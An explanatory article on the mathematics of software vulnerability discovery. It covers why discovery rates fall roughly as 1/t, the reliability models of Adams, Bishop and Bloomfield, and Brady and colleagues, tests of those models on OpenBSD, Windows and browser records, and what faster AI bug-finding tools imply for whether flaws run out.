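# How software vulnerabilities run out: the 1/t discovery curve and the long-run effect of better bug-finding tools

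## What does it mean to say that vulnerability discovery has a heavy tail?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something its designers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or taking control of the machine. Large programs contain many. Software makers and independent researchers look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while criminals and intelligence agencies look for them to use them. Anyone who looks for ten minutes can find some of them, but others go unnoticed in widely used code for a decade or longer.

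Vulnerability discovery has a heavy tail if the hard flaws are so numerous, and the hardest so difficult to find, that searchers keep finding new ones long after they would have run out if the flaws varied less in difficulty. The pace of discovery keeps slowing as the search goes on. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years over whether the search ever ends. The argument became much more practical in 2026, when AI systems began to find flaws by the thousand.

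### Bugs, patches and the search for flaws

A *bug* is a mistake in code that makes a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. If a hotel's booking website prints arrival dates with the day and month swapped, that is a bug, but it doesn't let anyone do something they shouldn't be able to do. Now suppose a guest notices that the address of her booking page ends in 5141, changes the last digit to a 2, and sees a stranger's name and passport number. The bug that allows this is also a *vulnerability*, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *Software Vulnerability* as a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. NIST's more general entry, *vulnerability*, also includes weak procedures, such as a receptionist handing out room keys without asking for a name, but only software flaws matter here.

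Until someone notices the trick with the booking number, the vulnerability is *latent*, meaning that it is in the code but nobody knows about it. If a thief notices it first and keeps quiet, it becomes dangerous, but the maker of the site still does not know there is anything to fix. A vulnerability the maker does not know about is a *zero-day*, and NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. Once the maker learns of the problem, its programmers write a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the flaw. If three hundred other hotels run the same booking software, the patch protects only those that install it.

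At about this point the flaw usually gets a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities. According to the program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that people discussing it know they mean the same thing, and the data describing that vulnerability is its *CVE record*. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Because a record appears only after somebody has found a flaw and reported it, the catalogue measures discovery, and the number of new records can double whether the stock of latent vulnerabilities is shrinking, growing or barely changing.

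*Search effort* is the total work that people and machines have spent looking for flaws in a program so far, measured in hours, test runs or computing cost. It differs from calendar time because a thousand machines can do 10,000 hours of searching in ten hours. *Findability*, usually written λ, is the chance that one unit of search effort finds a given flaw. The trick with the booking number has a high findability because any curious guest might try it. Another flaw on the same site might appear only when a guest with an apostrophe in her surname cancels during the hour when the clocks go back, so its λ is tiny. A tester trying things at random might need millions of attempts to find it, yet it could expose the same passport numbers, because how hard a flaw is to find doesn't determine how much harm it can do.

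Testers tend to find the easy flaws first. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson of Cambridge University imagined a tester who, after about ten minutes, finds a bug with an average time to failure of ten minutes, and then, with some luck, finds a 42-minute bug after half an hour. In a large program the luck averages out, and the flaws left after a long search are mostly hard to find. How many of these remain depends on how the difficulty of finding a flaw varies from one flaw to the next.

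### Two programs with 800 flaws each

Two imaginary programs each have 800 vulnerabilities. In the uniform program, every flaw takes an average of 10,000 hours of search to find, so λ is 1/10,000 per hour. In the layered program, a hundred flaws each take between 1 and 10 hours on average, another hundred take between 10 and 100 hours, and so on through eight tenfold bands, with the last hundred taking between 10 million and 100 million hours each.

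The chance that a flaw with findability λ is still hidden after *t* hours is e^(−λt). In the uniform program, that chance is the same for all 800 flaws. After 10,000 hours it is e^(−1), or 37%, so searchers have found 63% of the flaws, about 506. After 100,000 hours it is e^(−10), roughly one in 22,000, and the expected number left is 0.04, so searchers have very likely found them all.

The layered program behaves quite differently. After 10,000 hours, searchers have found most of the flaws in the four easiest bands plus some lucky early finds from the harder ones, about 425 in all. Multiplying the effort by ten, to 100,000 hours, brings in only about 100 more, and so does multiplying it by ten again. The expected totals, if the flaws lie evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band, are these:

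| Search effort (hours) | Found in the uniform program | Found in the layered program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 325 |
| 10,000 | 506 | 425 |
| 100,000 | 800 | 525 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 625 |
| 10,000,000 | 800 | 721 |

For the first thousand hours, the layered program looks much worse than the uniform one because searchers keep finding its easy flaws. At some point before 10,000 hours, the number of flaws found in the uniform program overtakes the number found in the layered one. By 100,000 hours, searchers have found every flaw in the uniform program, while 275 remain in the layered one.

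A flaw's discovery time is how long it takes somebody to find it. Vulnerability discovery is *heavy-tailed* when very long discovery times are far more common than an exponential distribution allows. The uniform program's discovery times are exponential, so each equal stretch of effort removes the same share of the remaining flaws. The layered program still has 375 of its 800 flaws, or 47%, after 10,000 hours. If its discovery times were exponential too, 100,000 hours would leave 800 × 0.47¹⁰, or less than one flaw, but 275 actually remain, and their long discovery times make up the tail.

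Each flaw in the layered program still has an exponential waiting time. The heavy tail comes entirely from mixing flaws that differ greatly in how easy they are to find.

Averages are a poor guide to such a mixture. The middle flaw of the layered program takes about 10,000 hours, the same as every flaw in the uniform program, so in one sense the two are equally hard. But the mean over the layered program's 800 flaws is about 5.4 million hours, because the last band, with an eighth of the flaws, accounts for nine tenths of the total. (Strictly, mathematicians reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions whose tail outlasts every exponential for ever. The layered program meets that standard only up to about 100 million hours, where its bands stop. Beyond that point its last flaws do disappear exponentially.)

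A searcher sees a *discovery rate*, the number of new flaws per unit of search effort, that falls slowly and does not quite reach zero. Between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, the layered program yields about one flaw for every 900 hours of work. Over the next tenfold stretch, it yields one for every 9,000 hours. When total effort grows tenfold, the discovery rate falls to a tenth, which is the 1/t law. The program's equal bands follow the appendix to Anderson's paper, where a failure rate that falls as 1/t goes together with a spread of flaws that puts equal numbers in every tenfold band of findability.

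Both programs are frozen, and Anderson likewise assumed that nobody reintroduces bugs during the search. But programmers keep changing most real programs, and some of the new code brings new vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities in a program still being developed therefore depends on this *replenishment* as well as on how hard the old flaws are to find.

### Two other heavy tails

The literature on vulnerabilities describes two other heavy tails, which concern attacks and repairs rather than the difficulty of finding a flaw. Luca Allodi, in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, examined 75.7 million attacks on 374 vulnerabilities between 2009 and 2012 and found that, except in plug-ins such as Flash Player, fewer than 10% of the attacked flaws received more than 90% of the attacks. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied the code histories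 of Mozilla's software and two web servers, Apache httpd and Tomcat, and found that fixes come in bursts, with no fixes or one on very many days and a large batch on a few.

Either pattern could appear in the uniform program. Allodi tentatively explained his by suggesting that an attacker who already has one reliable exploit gains little from another, which would be true however easy the other flaws were to find. The pattern in fixes may arise because developers save up repairs for a release. So heavy-tailed attacks or fixes are not evidence that a program still has a long tail of undiscovered flaws, even though the same term is used for discovery.

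### What a burst of bug finding leaves behind

The difference between the two programs matters most when a much better search tool arrives. Suppose that searchers have spent 10,000 hours on each program and repaired everything they found, which leaves 294 flaws in the uniform program and 375 in the layered one. They then get a tool that searches 100 times as fast. Both teams would see a surge of discoveries in the first 100 hours. The tool would find about 186 flaws in the uniform program, where the old methods would have found three, and about 30 in the layered program, where the old methods would probably have found none.

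After 1,000 hours with the new tool, the uniform program has no flaws left, while the layered program still has about 271. The burst of discoveries cleared one layer of flaws, and the tool is now finding those in the next layer, about one every 25 hours. An attacker with the same tool could find them just as fast.

Something like the first stage of this has happened to Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that a search with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs, and that an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 vulnerabilities. One would expect a jump like this from a stronger tool whether or not all the bugs can eventually be found. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all, but the layered program's 800 flaws are finite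 too, and that alone does not make it possible to find every one.

Mozilla's better argument is that there is a limit to how hard flaws are to find. The Firefox team had seen no bug from the AI model that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it reasoned that software designed in modules so that people can follow it does not hide flaws of unlimited subtlety. If that is right, the hardest bands may not exist. If the layered program stops at the 1-million-hour band, it has six bands and 600 flaws, and 10,000 hours with the new tool leave about nine of them. With all eight bands, the same run leaves 175. A good tool can therefore exhaust a heavy tail if the limit on difficulty is low enough.

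Opinions differ on whether real code runs out of vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that each new generation of AI models might go on finding more elaborate flaws, but guesses that Mythos Preview and the tools before it have already found 70–80% of the severe ones in the code they reviewed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that code contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues call it an open question whether finding vulnerabilities eventually causes *depletion*, a lasting fall in the number of latent ones. The layered program suggests one reason the question is hard to settle by watching the search. If its bands had continued without end past 100 million hours, the first million hours of work would have found, on average, less than one additional flaw.

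## Why would the rate of discovery fall as 1/t?

A single flaw rarely stays hidden long past its average discovery time, because its chance of staying hidden after search effort t is e^(−λt), where λ is its discovery rate, and this shrinks exponentially. Engineers who measured large programs found that the failures of a whole program did not die out this quickly. Failures kept coming as testing went on, and each improvement took longer than the one before.

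These engineers worked on reliability, so they counted crashes and wrong answers, most of which would be no use to an attacker. Anderson points out that the same mathematics applies to any type of bug, including bugs that breach a security policy, as long as there are enough of them for statistics to work and everybody counts them the same way. In this literature, a flaw's findability is its *failure rate*, the average number of failures it causes per hour of running. If programmers remove each flaw the first time it causes a failure, the program's overall failure rate is also its discovery rate.

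### Flaws that show themselves once in 5,000 years

Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known measurements in 1984, in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*. He studied the design errors that customers had reported in IBM's mainframe software, in reports that Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, dates to 1975–1980, and he estimated how often each error would make the software fail for a single user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his figures for nine products. The averages are these:

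| Average time between failures (years of use) | Share of all flaws | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Adams could see flaws that show up only about once in 5,000 years of use because many customers ran the same software, and their hours of use add up. The nine products were also very similar, with the rarest class making up between 31% and 34% of the flaws in each.

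The flaws in the bottom two rows make up 1.4% of the total but cause more than half of the failures, so removing a handful of flaws improves the software a great deal. After that, the improvement slows down. Based on these figures, if IBM had removed each flaw the first time it caused a failure anywhere, the failure rate would have dropped to 38% of its starting value after 10 years of combined use, 12% after 100 years and 2.4% after 1,000. If the same flaws had all failed at one average rate, the failure rate would have dropped to about 0.02% of its starting value after 1,000 years.

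*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a 1999 Cambridge technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball, credits Adams with first measuring the general pattern. In a large system, the chance that the t-th test fails falls as k/t, where k is a constant, rather than exponentially, as e^(−λt).

Brady and colleagues cite a second result as equivalent to this one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) asked how long engineers would have to test a flight-control program to show that it was safe enough. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to failure must be ten billion hours. Testing one copy long enough to expect a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Brady and colleagues conclude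 from this, as a rule of thumb, that software with an average time to failure of 10,000 hours needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli's argument is about the testing needed to prove that a program is reliable, and a program could be reliable before anyone had proved it. But if the failure rate falls as k/t, the average time to failure is t/k, so adding an hour to it takes k more hours of testing. Their rule then also describes the testing needed to make software reliable in the first place.

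### Adding up the flaws

The 1/t law follows from adding up the exponential curves for many flaws, provided the flaws differ in difficulty in the right way. A flaw with findability λ adds λe^(−λt) to the discovery rate at search effort t, where λ is the chance that the next hour of search finds it and e^(−λt) is the chance that nobody has found it yet. The program's discovery rate is the sum of these terms over all its original flaws.

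Now suppose that the number of flaws is inversely proportional to their findability, so that between λ and a slightly larger value λ + dλ there are (k/λ)dλ of them. This is the same as saying that every tenfold band of findability holds the same number of flaws, namely k × ln 10, or about 2.3k. In the layered program of the previous section each band holds 100 flaws, so k is about 43. Multiplying the number of flaws at each λ by what each one contributes gives

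(k/λ) × λe^(−λt) = k·e^(−λt).

The λ in front cancels because flaws that are ten times as hard to find turn up a tenth as often, but there are ten times as many of them in a range of λ of the same width. The discovery rate is then the integral of k·e^(−λt) over all values of λ, which is k/t. Integrating k/t over the whole search gives the number of flaws found so far, which grows as k·ln t.

For the layered program, the formula gives a discovery rate of 43/10,000 after 10,000 hours, or about one new flaw every 230 hours. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 43 × 2.3 flaws, or about 100, as in the earlier table. The formula holds while the search is well past the easiest flaws and well short of the hardest ones. For this program, that means from a few hours to several million hours.

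After t hours of searching, flaws with a findability well above 1/t are gone and those well below it rarely turn up, so most discoveries come from flaws with a findability near 1/t. There are roughly k of these, and each has about a 1/t chance of being found in the next hour.

This derivation doesn't explain why programmers would leave flaws in these proportions. One reason the proportions are plausible is that obscure flaws need several conditions at once. On the hotel's booking site, the chance of triggering the flaw is the product of the chances of the apostrophe, the cancellation and the clock change. Modest differences in the number of conditions can therefore spread λ over many powers of ten, and a spread that wide may look nearly even across the few bands that any one search covers.

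A small experiment also suggests a 1/t law. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the journal version of their paper, Butler and Finelli used data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected while debugging six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% in six stages. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that chance against the number of bugs removed, so that each removal cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. A constant factor per bug means that the bugs' failure rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 1/t law with k at about 0.7. The points scatter widely around the line, and a handful of bugs per program is weak evidence. Butler and Finelli used the line to show how bad the prospects were for aircraft software, since finding the 23rd bug at ten inputs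 a second would take 340,000 years.

### A ceiling that needs only the number of flaws

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, proved an upper limit on the discovery rate that holds whatever the mix of easy and hard flaws. After search effort t, a flaw with findability λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the rate. Very easy flaws contribute almost nothing because somebody has already found them, and very hard ones contribute almost nothing because they so rarely show up. The contribution is largest in between, at λ = 1/t, where the derivative, e^(−λt)(1 − λt), is zero. The maximum is 1/(e·t), where e ≈ 2.718.

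Each flaw contributes at most 1/(e·t) to the discovery rate, so a program with N flaws cannot have a rate above N/(e·t). The proof takes three lines of school calculus, and calculating the limit requires only a rough count of the program's flaws. The limit doesn't determine when searchers will find a particular flaw, or whether they ever will.

After 10,000 hours, the ceiling for either of the two 800-flaw programs is one discovery every 34 hours. The uniform program yields flaws at exactly that rate because all of its flaws have a λ of 1/10,000. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a program reaches the ceiling only when its flaws are all equally hard to find. The layered program yields one flaw every 230 hours, nearly seven times more slowly. If the flaws lie evenly across R tenfold bands, the ceiling is at most 2.3R/e times the true rate, or 4.2 times for five bands. Bishop and Bloomfield conclude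 that for most realistic software the ceiling is too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten.

The theory has been checked against several sets of failure records. The cleanest came from PODS, an experiment in which researchers ran three versions of a program side by side on random inputs, fixed each discrepancy and continued testing. Together, the three versions had 31 distinct flaws. Most of the times to failure were at least as long as the minimum the theory predicted, and the one that fell far short came from a flaw that a correction had introduced. For a telephone switch in commercial use, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. It dropped again after long use, apparently when new sites with different settings came into service. Two older data sets varied widely, and at times the software failed more often than the theory allows.

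For the field records, Bishop and Bloomfield had to guess the number of flaws, and they used one and a half times the number already known. They made this guess after the failures had happened, so these tests were easier to pass than a true forecast would have been.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Brady and colleagues reached a similar result by treating a program under test like a physical system that is cooling down, with a temperature of 1/t. Their report applies the same mathematics to mutations in a living species. They did the work in 1995 and 1996, and learned of Bishop and Bloomfield's paper only when a conference referee pointed it out.

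Let N be the number of flaws left after t tests, N₀ the number at the start, and E the chance that the next test fails. If every failure leads to the removal of the flaw that caused it, N falls at the rate E. Brady and colleagues define an entropy, as physicists do, by adding up each change in E divided by the temperature, which here is 1/t. This entropy equals N + Et. It starts at N₀ and falls as testing goes on, because E falls, so N + Et is at most N₀. Et is therefore at most N₀ − N, the number of flaws found so far.

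The 1/t ceiling doesn't depend on the physics. The number of flaws found so far is the discovery rate added up over the whole search. Since the rate has never been lower than its present value E, that sum is at least Et. So Et stays below some constant k, smaller than N₀, and E is at most k/t. Bishop and Bloomfield get a lower ceiling because they also use each flaw's exponential waiting time.

Brady and colleagues also argue that E is close to k/t, not just below it, over a wide range of t. They write Et as k − g, where g is the shortfall. The shortfall cannot keep growing as a power of t, or it would exceed k. If it shrinks quickly, say as A/t for some constant A, it accounts for less than one flaw after more than A tests, so they ignore it. If it changes very slowly, they treat it as a constant and absorb it into k. The result is E ≈ k/t for any t much larger than the initial number of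 flaws and much smaller than the number of different inputs the program can receive. This range is enormous for real software, because testers normally run more tests than there are flaws but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

The explanation is presented as rigorous. The ceiling is rigorous, but the second half of the argument is weaker because g can behave in other ways. In the uniform program, Et peaks at 10,000 hours, where the shortfall is zero, and by 100,000 hours the shortfall is nearly equal to k. With k set at that peak, the formula k/t would predict a new flaw every 340 hours at 100,000 hours, but the true expected rate is one every 275,000 hours. The argument rules out such a program only by assuming that g either dies away or hardly changes. The 1/t law therefore depends on a program having a broad mix of easy and hard flaws, and whether real programs have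 one has to be measured.

Brady and colleagues run the earlier derivation backwards and show that if E is k/t over a wide range, the mix of flaws must follow k/λ over the corresponding range of findability. In their account, a tester measures this distribution in software that has already had a lot of testing, because some of the original flaws are gone and others are so hard to trigger that they almost never come to light. They don't claim that programmers originally write flaws in these proportions.

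### Slower and faster than 1/t

The same derivation works for other mixes of flaws. If the number of flaws at findability λ is proportional to λ^(α−2), with α positive, the discovery rate is the sum of λ^(α−1)e^(−λt) over all λ, because each flaw still contributes λe^(−λt). Substituting u = λt brings out a factor of t^(−α) and leaves a sum that doesn't depend on t, so the discovery rate falls as t^(−α). The exponent α is 1 when the flaws follow 1/λ, and smaller when the program has proportionately more hard flaws.

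The following table shows how many flaws searchers would find after the tenth hour for three values of α, assuming they found 100 between the first hour and the tenth.

| Hours of search | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 to 100 | 316 | 100 | 32 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,160 | 100 | 3 |
| Total | about 4,580 | 400 | about 145 |

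With α at 1.5, the total never passes 146, however long the search continues. For any α above 1, the total levels off, and a long enough search can find nearly everything. When α is exactly 1, the total keeps growing, but by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effort. When α is below 1, the total grows as t^(1−α), and each tenfold increase in effort yields more flaws than the one before, even though the hourly rate keeps falling.

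The measurements suggest that software often starts out with an α below 1. Brady and colleagues read Adams's tables as showing that the density of flaws varies as λ^(−1.5) among the flaws that show up often, which corresponds to an α of 0.5, and flattens to λ^(−1) among the rare ones. (They add that Adams misread his own tables, which give the density multiplied by λ.) The averages that Cobb and Mills reprint broadly agree. If the density followed 1/λ, every row would hold the same share of the flaws, and if it followed λ^(−1.5), each row would hold 1.8 times the share of the row for the next more frequent failures. In fact the shares grow by a factor of about 2.5 per row at the frequent end, 1.8 in the middle and only 1.2 between the two rarest classes. Some of that flattening may occur because customers can report only the failures they have met, so the rarest flaws are the most likely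 to be missing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system that show a similar pattern. After 40 failures the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and after 130 failures it was 1,054. Between those points the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the time to failure grew less than fourfold. Under the 1/t law both would have grown by the same factor. The figures imply an α of about 0.53. This is one program, and the times to failure come from a statistical model, as Littlewood and Strigini caution, but they report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their own work.

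A decline this slow cannot go on forever if the number of flaws is finite, because with α below 1 the number found would eventually exceed the number that exist. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling falls as 1/t, so a rate that falls as t^(−0.5) would eventually exceed it. The curve has to steepen before then, until it falls at least as fast as 1/t on average.

How soon this happens depends on N. In Littlewood and Strigini's data, total testing time divided by the time to failure rose from 22 to 70. Bishop and Bloomfield's result limits this ratio to N/e, so if the estimates are right, the program started with at least 190 flaws and still had at least 60 after the 130th failure. If it had started with 1,000, the slow decline could have lasted for at most 33 times as much testing again. For a program with millions of flaws, the bend could lie far beyond any search anybody will pay for, so knowing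 that N is finite doesn't help much in predicting the next ten years.

### What can bend the curve

The derivation assumes that there are many flaws, that repairs work, that the program doesn't change and that the search method stays the same. When one of these assumptions fails, the curve moves in a fairly predictable direction.

When a program has few flaws, discoveries are too sparse to form a smooth curve. Once a single flaw remains, the expected rate of discovery falls exponentially, so small programs run out of flaws faster than the 1/t law predicts. Large programs do the same at the very end of their lives, after the search has reached the flaws that are hardest to find.

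Bad repairs push the failure rate up. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix something else. If they are right, the assumption of perfect repair fit IBM poorly in the 1970s. Even so, the curve can keep its 1/t shape. Some researchers assume that only 85% of failures lead to the net removal of a flaw, and Brady and colleagues find that the analysis still holds, with a ceiling about a sixth higher. Bishop and Bloomfield reason that a flaw introduced by a repair has the same ceiling on its failure rate as any other, counted from the date of the repair, so after enough further use it matters no more than the flaw it replaced. Reliability can be much worse in the short run, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, because there is no limit to how serious a newly introduced flaw might be.

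Slow diagnosis also raises the failure rate. If programmers need d failures to find the cause, the ceiling on that rate becomes d times as high. According to Anderson, Adams reported that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time a customer reported them, which would make d equal to 8. Only the first of those eight reports counts as a discovery, though, because IBM already knew about the flaw when the others arrived.

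New code adds flaws, and so keeps the discovery rate above what k/t would predict for as long as programmers go on writing it.

Changing the search method has the most dramatic effect. Brady and colleagues describe a common experience in which a group of testers works on a program until it hardly ever fails for them, then hands it to somebody else, who finds several important bugs almost at once. The first group had tested only the parts of the program that its habits led it to. In Brady and colleagues' model, testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the tests that were run, which is the "Murphy's law" of their title, and every flaw outside the tested area remains.

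Bishop and Bloomfield model this by dividing a program's possible inputs into separate modes of use. The failure rate jumps each time users move to a new mode and then declines again, so its graph is saw-toothed. Once users have been through every mode, the ceiling on the failure rate is the same as if they had mixed the modes from the start.

A faster tool speeds up discovery only temporarily. When the searchers on the layered program switch to a tool that is a hundred times faster, they go from finding one flaw every 230 hours to finding one about every two hours. After 10,000 hours with the tool, they are back to one every 230 hours. By then they have found about 200 more flaws, and those that remain are about 100 times as hard to find as the ones they were finding before the switch. This return to the old pace underlies Anderson's conclusion that, in the long run and other things being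 equal, easier bug finding helps attackers and defenders alike.

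## Do the records of reported vulnerabilities fit a 1/t curve?

Testing the 1/t law on security flaws requires a list of discoveries with the hours of search behind each one, but public databases record dates instead of hours. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, knew of no vulnerability database with accurate information on effort. He thought this would probably never change, because many of the people who find flaws don't work for the software's maker. Nearly everyone who has tested the curve on security records has therefore used calendar time in place of search effort. Their results range from ranking the curve best of seven models to rejecting it outright, and the use of calendar time explains much of the disagreement.

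### Sixty-eight discoveries in OpenBSD

In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) studied version 2.2 of the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers audit their code for security and publish every change to it. He listed the known vulnerabilities from the project's web page and four public databases, then searched old copies of the source code to find when programmers introduced and repaired each flaw. He kept only flaws that were already present when version 2.2 came out. Between December 1997 and May 2002 (54 months), he counted 68 separate discoveries: 19 in 1998, 17 in each of the next two years, 13 in 2001 and two in the first five months of 2002.

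Ozment fitted seven models from reliability engineering to these dates. Three passed his tests of accuracy, and Musa's logarithmic model was the best at predicting the next discovery from the earlier ones. In that model the discovery rate is k/(t₀ + t), where k and t₀ are constants. This is the 1/t law with the clock started t₀ earlier, so the rate is almost constant while t is much smaller than t₀ and close to k/t once t is much larger.

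The fitted rate roughly halved, from 0.059 vulnerabilities a day at release to 0.031 at the end of the record. Those figures put t₀ at about five years, longer than the 54-month record, so the data stop before the part of the curve where a 1/t decline would be visible. Musa's model was also only slightly more accurate than the linear Littlewood-Verrall model, whose rate falls in the long run as t^(−0.5). On Ozment's measure of predictive accuracy, where lower is better, Musa's model scored 148.4 and the Littlewood-Verrall model scored 150.5. Sixty-eight discoveries are too few to distinguish a 1/t decline from a t^(−0.5) decline.

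Ozment also estimated that searchers had found 58.4% of the program's vulnerabilities by the end of the study, which implies a total of about 116. But Musa's formula has no total, because the count it predicts keeps growing with the logarithm of time. The fitted curve, if extended, passes 116 a little under ten years after the release and keeps rising. The 58.4% is therefore better read as a sign of how far the discovery rate had dropped than as a share of a known total.

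Ozment also used the Laplace test, which checks whether events bunch towards the start of a period, to see whether the discovery rate had declined at all. The 68 discoveries did not bunch enough to rule out a constant rate, and he called the results inconclusive. A possible reason, he suggested, was that many more people were probably looking for flaws at the end of the study than at the beginning, because interest in computer security had grown rapidly between 1997 and 2002.

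### Five curves and three operating systems

In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, published the same year, Alhazmi and Malaiya compared five curves on the public records of Windows 95 (50 known vulnerabilities), Red Hat Linux 6.2 (118) and Windows XP (88). The curve they call Anderson's has a rate of k/t, where t is months since release. Musa's curve is the same but adds a constant to t. They took two more from Eric Rescorla's work, one whose rate changes linearly and one whose rate falls exponentially.

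The fifth, a logistic curve, was their own. Its monthly rate of discovery is proportional both to the number of vulnerabilities found so far, which stands in for the system's growing popularity, and to the number still to be found. The running total climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off, tracing a stretched S.

The table gives the p-value of each fit. Alhazmi and Malaiya rejected a curve when its p-value fell below 0.05.

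| Curve | Windows 95 | Red Hat Linux 6.2 | Windows XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, k/t from release | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Musa's logarithmic | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.965 |
| Exponential | below 0.02 | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| Straight-line rate | 0.0035 | 0.915 | 0.99997 |
| Logistic | 0.999999 | 0.996 | 0.918 |

Anderson's curve failed on all three systems, and on Windows 95 it predicted a negative number of vulnerabilities in the early months. Musa's curve, which behaves the same way in the long run, passed on two of the three, but its fitted constants make it almost a straight line over the period of the data. For Red Hat, the fitted t₀ is about 3,100 months, as if testers had worked on the system at the same pace for 260 years before its release, and the predicted rate falls by less than 2% over the 58 months of data. For Windows XP, t₀ is about 300 years. The good fit is therefore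 evidence of a steady rate of reports, but it is not evidence for or against a 1/t decline.

The fitted constants also show how little a record of discoveries reveals about the flaws that remain. For Red Hat, the exponential curve gave a total of about 5,630 vulnerabilities, of which searchers had found 2%. The logistic curve gave a total of 125, of which they had found 94%. (The exponential fits for the two versions of Windows also gave totals of about 5,630, probably because the data didn't determine the total and the fitting software stayed near its starting guess.) The logistic curve was clearly better for Red Hat on a second measure of fit, which penalises extra constants. But undiscovered flaws don't appear in the record, so two curves that both pass a test on past discoveries can still imply very different numbers of remaining flaws.

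Even where the S-shaped curve levels off, depletion may not be the cause. Alhazmi and Malaiya attributed the levelling off to both fewer remaining flaws and reduced attention, and few people still used Windows 95 by the time of their study. They expected reports for Windows XP to level off eventually too. When they compared the models again in 2008, a curve with a steadily rising rate had a p-value of 0.97 on Windows XP, against 0.147 for the logistic curve.

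### Thirty browser releases

The people who proposed these curves had mostly tested them on data they chose themselves. Nguyen and Massacci (2013) tested them independently in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*. They collected the vulnerabilities of 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari under several definitions of a vulnerability. They then fitted eight curves to the data available six months after each release, seven months after, and so on, which gave them 4,063 samples. A curve scored one point for each sample it fitted well and half a point for each inconclusive fit, and they rejected curves whose scores stayed below half the maximum.

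Anderson's curve stayed below that line at every age. When Nguyen and Massacci fitted it to the whole recorded life of each release, it failed on about 90% of them. Musa's curve was adequate for the first year and got worse after that. The simplest model, a constant rate, did best in the first 12 months, and the logistic curve did best in the second and third years. No curve was good for older releases, and none could predict two years ahead.

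Nguyen and Massacci call the failure of Anderson's curve "a first evidence that reliability and security obey different laws". Their study is larger and more careful than its predecessors, but it can't support a conclusion that strong. Researchers pay attention to a browser release for a short time and then move on to the next one. Nguyen and Massacci write that nobody looks for vulnerabilities in Firefox 2 any more, and that new entries for it are a by-product of research on later versions. The number of months since release is therefore a very poor measure of how much anybody has searched that release.

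Both studies also have a statistical problem, because they apply a chi-square test to running totals. The test assumes that the counts are independent, but June's total includes every discovery in May's, so the p-values don't have their usual meaning. The graphs show the very poor fits of Anderson's curve even without the test, but the p-values close to 1 deserve less trust.

### Months in place of hours

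The layered program obeys the 1/t law closely, which makes it useful for measuring how much calendar time can distort the curve. The table shows how many of its 800 flaws searchers would find in the four years after its release under four patterns of work.

| Search effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None before release, then 1,000 hours a month | 433 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
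| 100,000 hours before release, then 1,000 hours a month | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000 hours before release, then enough to double the total every year | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100,000 hours before release, then 50,000, 200,000, 100,000 and 10,000 hours in successive years | 18 | 37 | 11 | 1 |

Every row uses the same program and the same law. If nobody has searched before the release and the pace is steady, calendar time is proportional to effort and the record follows a 1/t curve. The tests of Anderson's curve assumed this case, which requires an enormous count in the first year that none of these records contains. But software makers test their products before selling them. After 100,000 hours of testing, another 12,000 hours a year hardly changes the total effort, so the yearly count stays almost level, much as it did for Red Hat.

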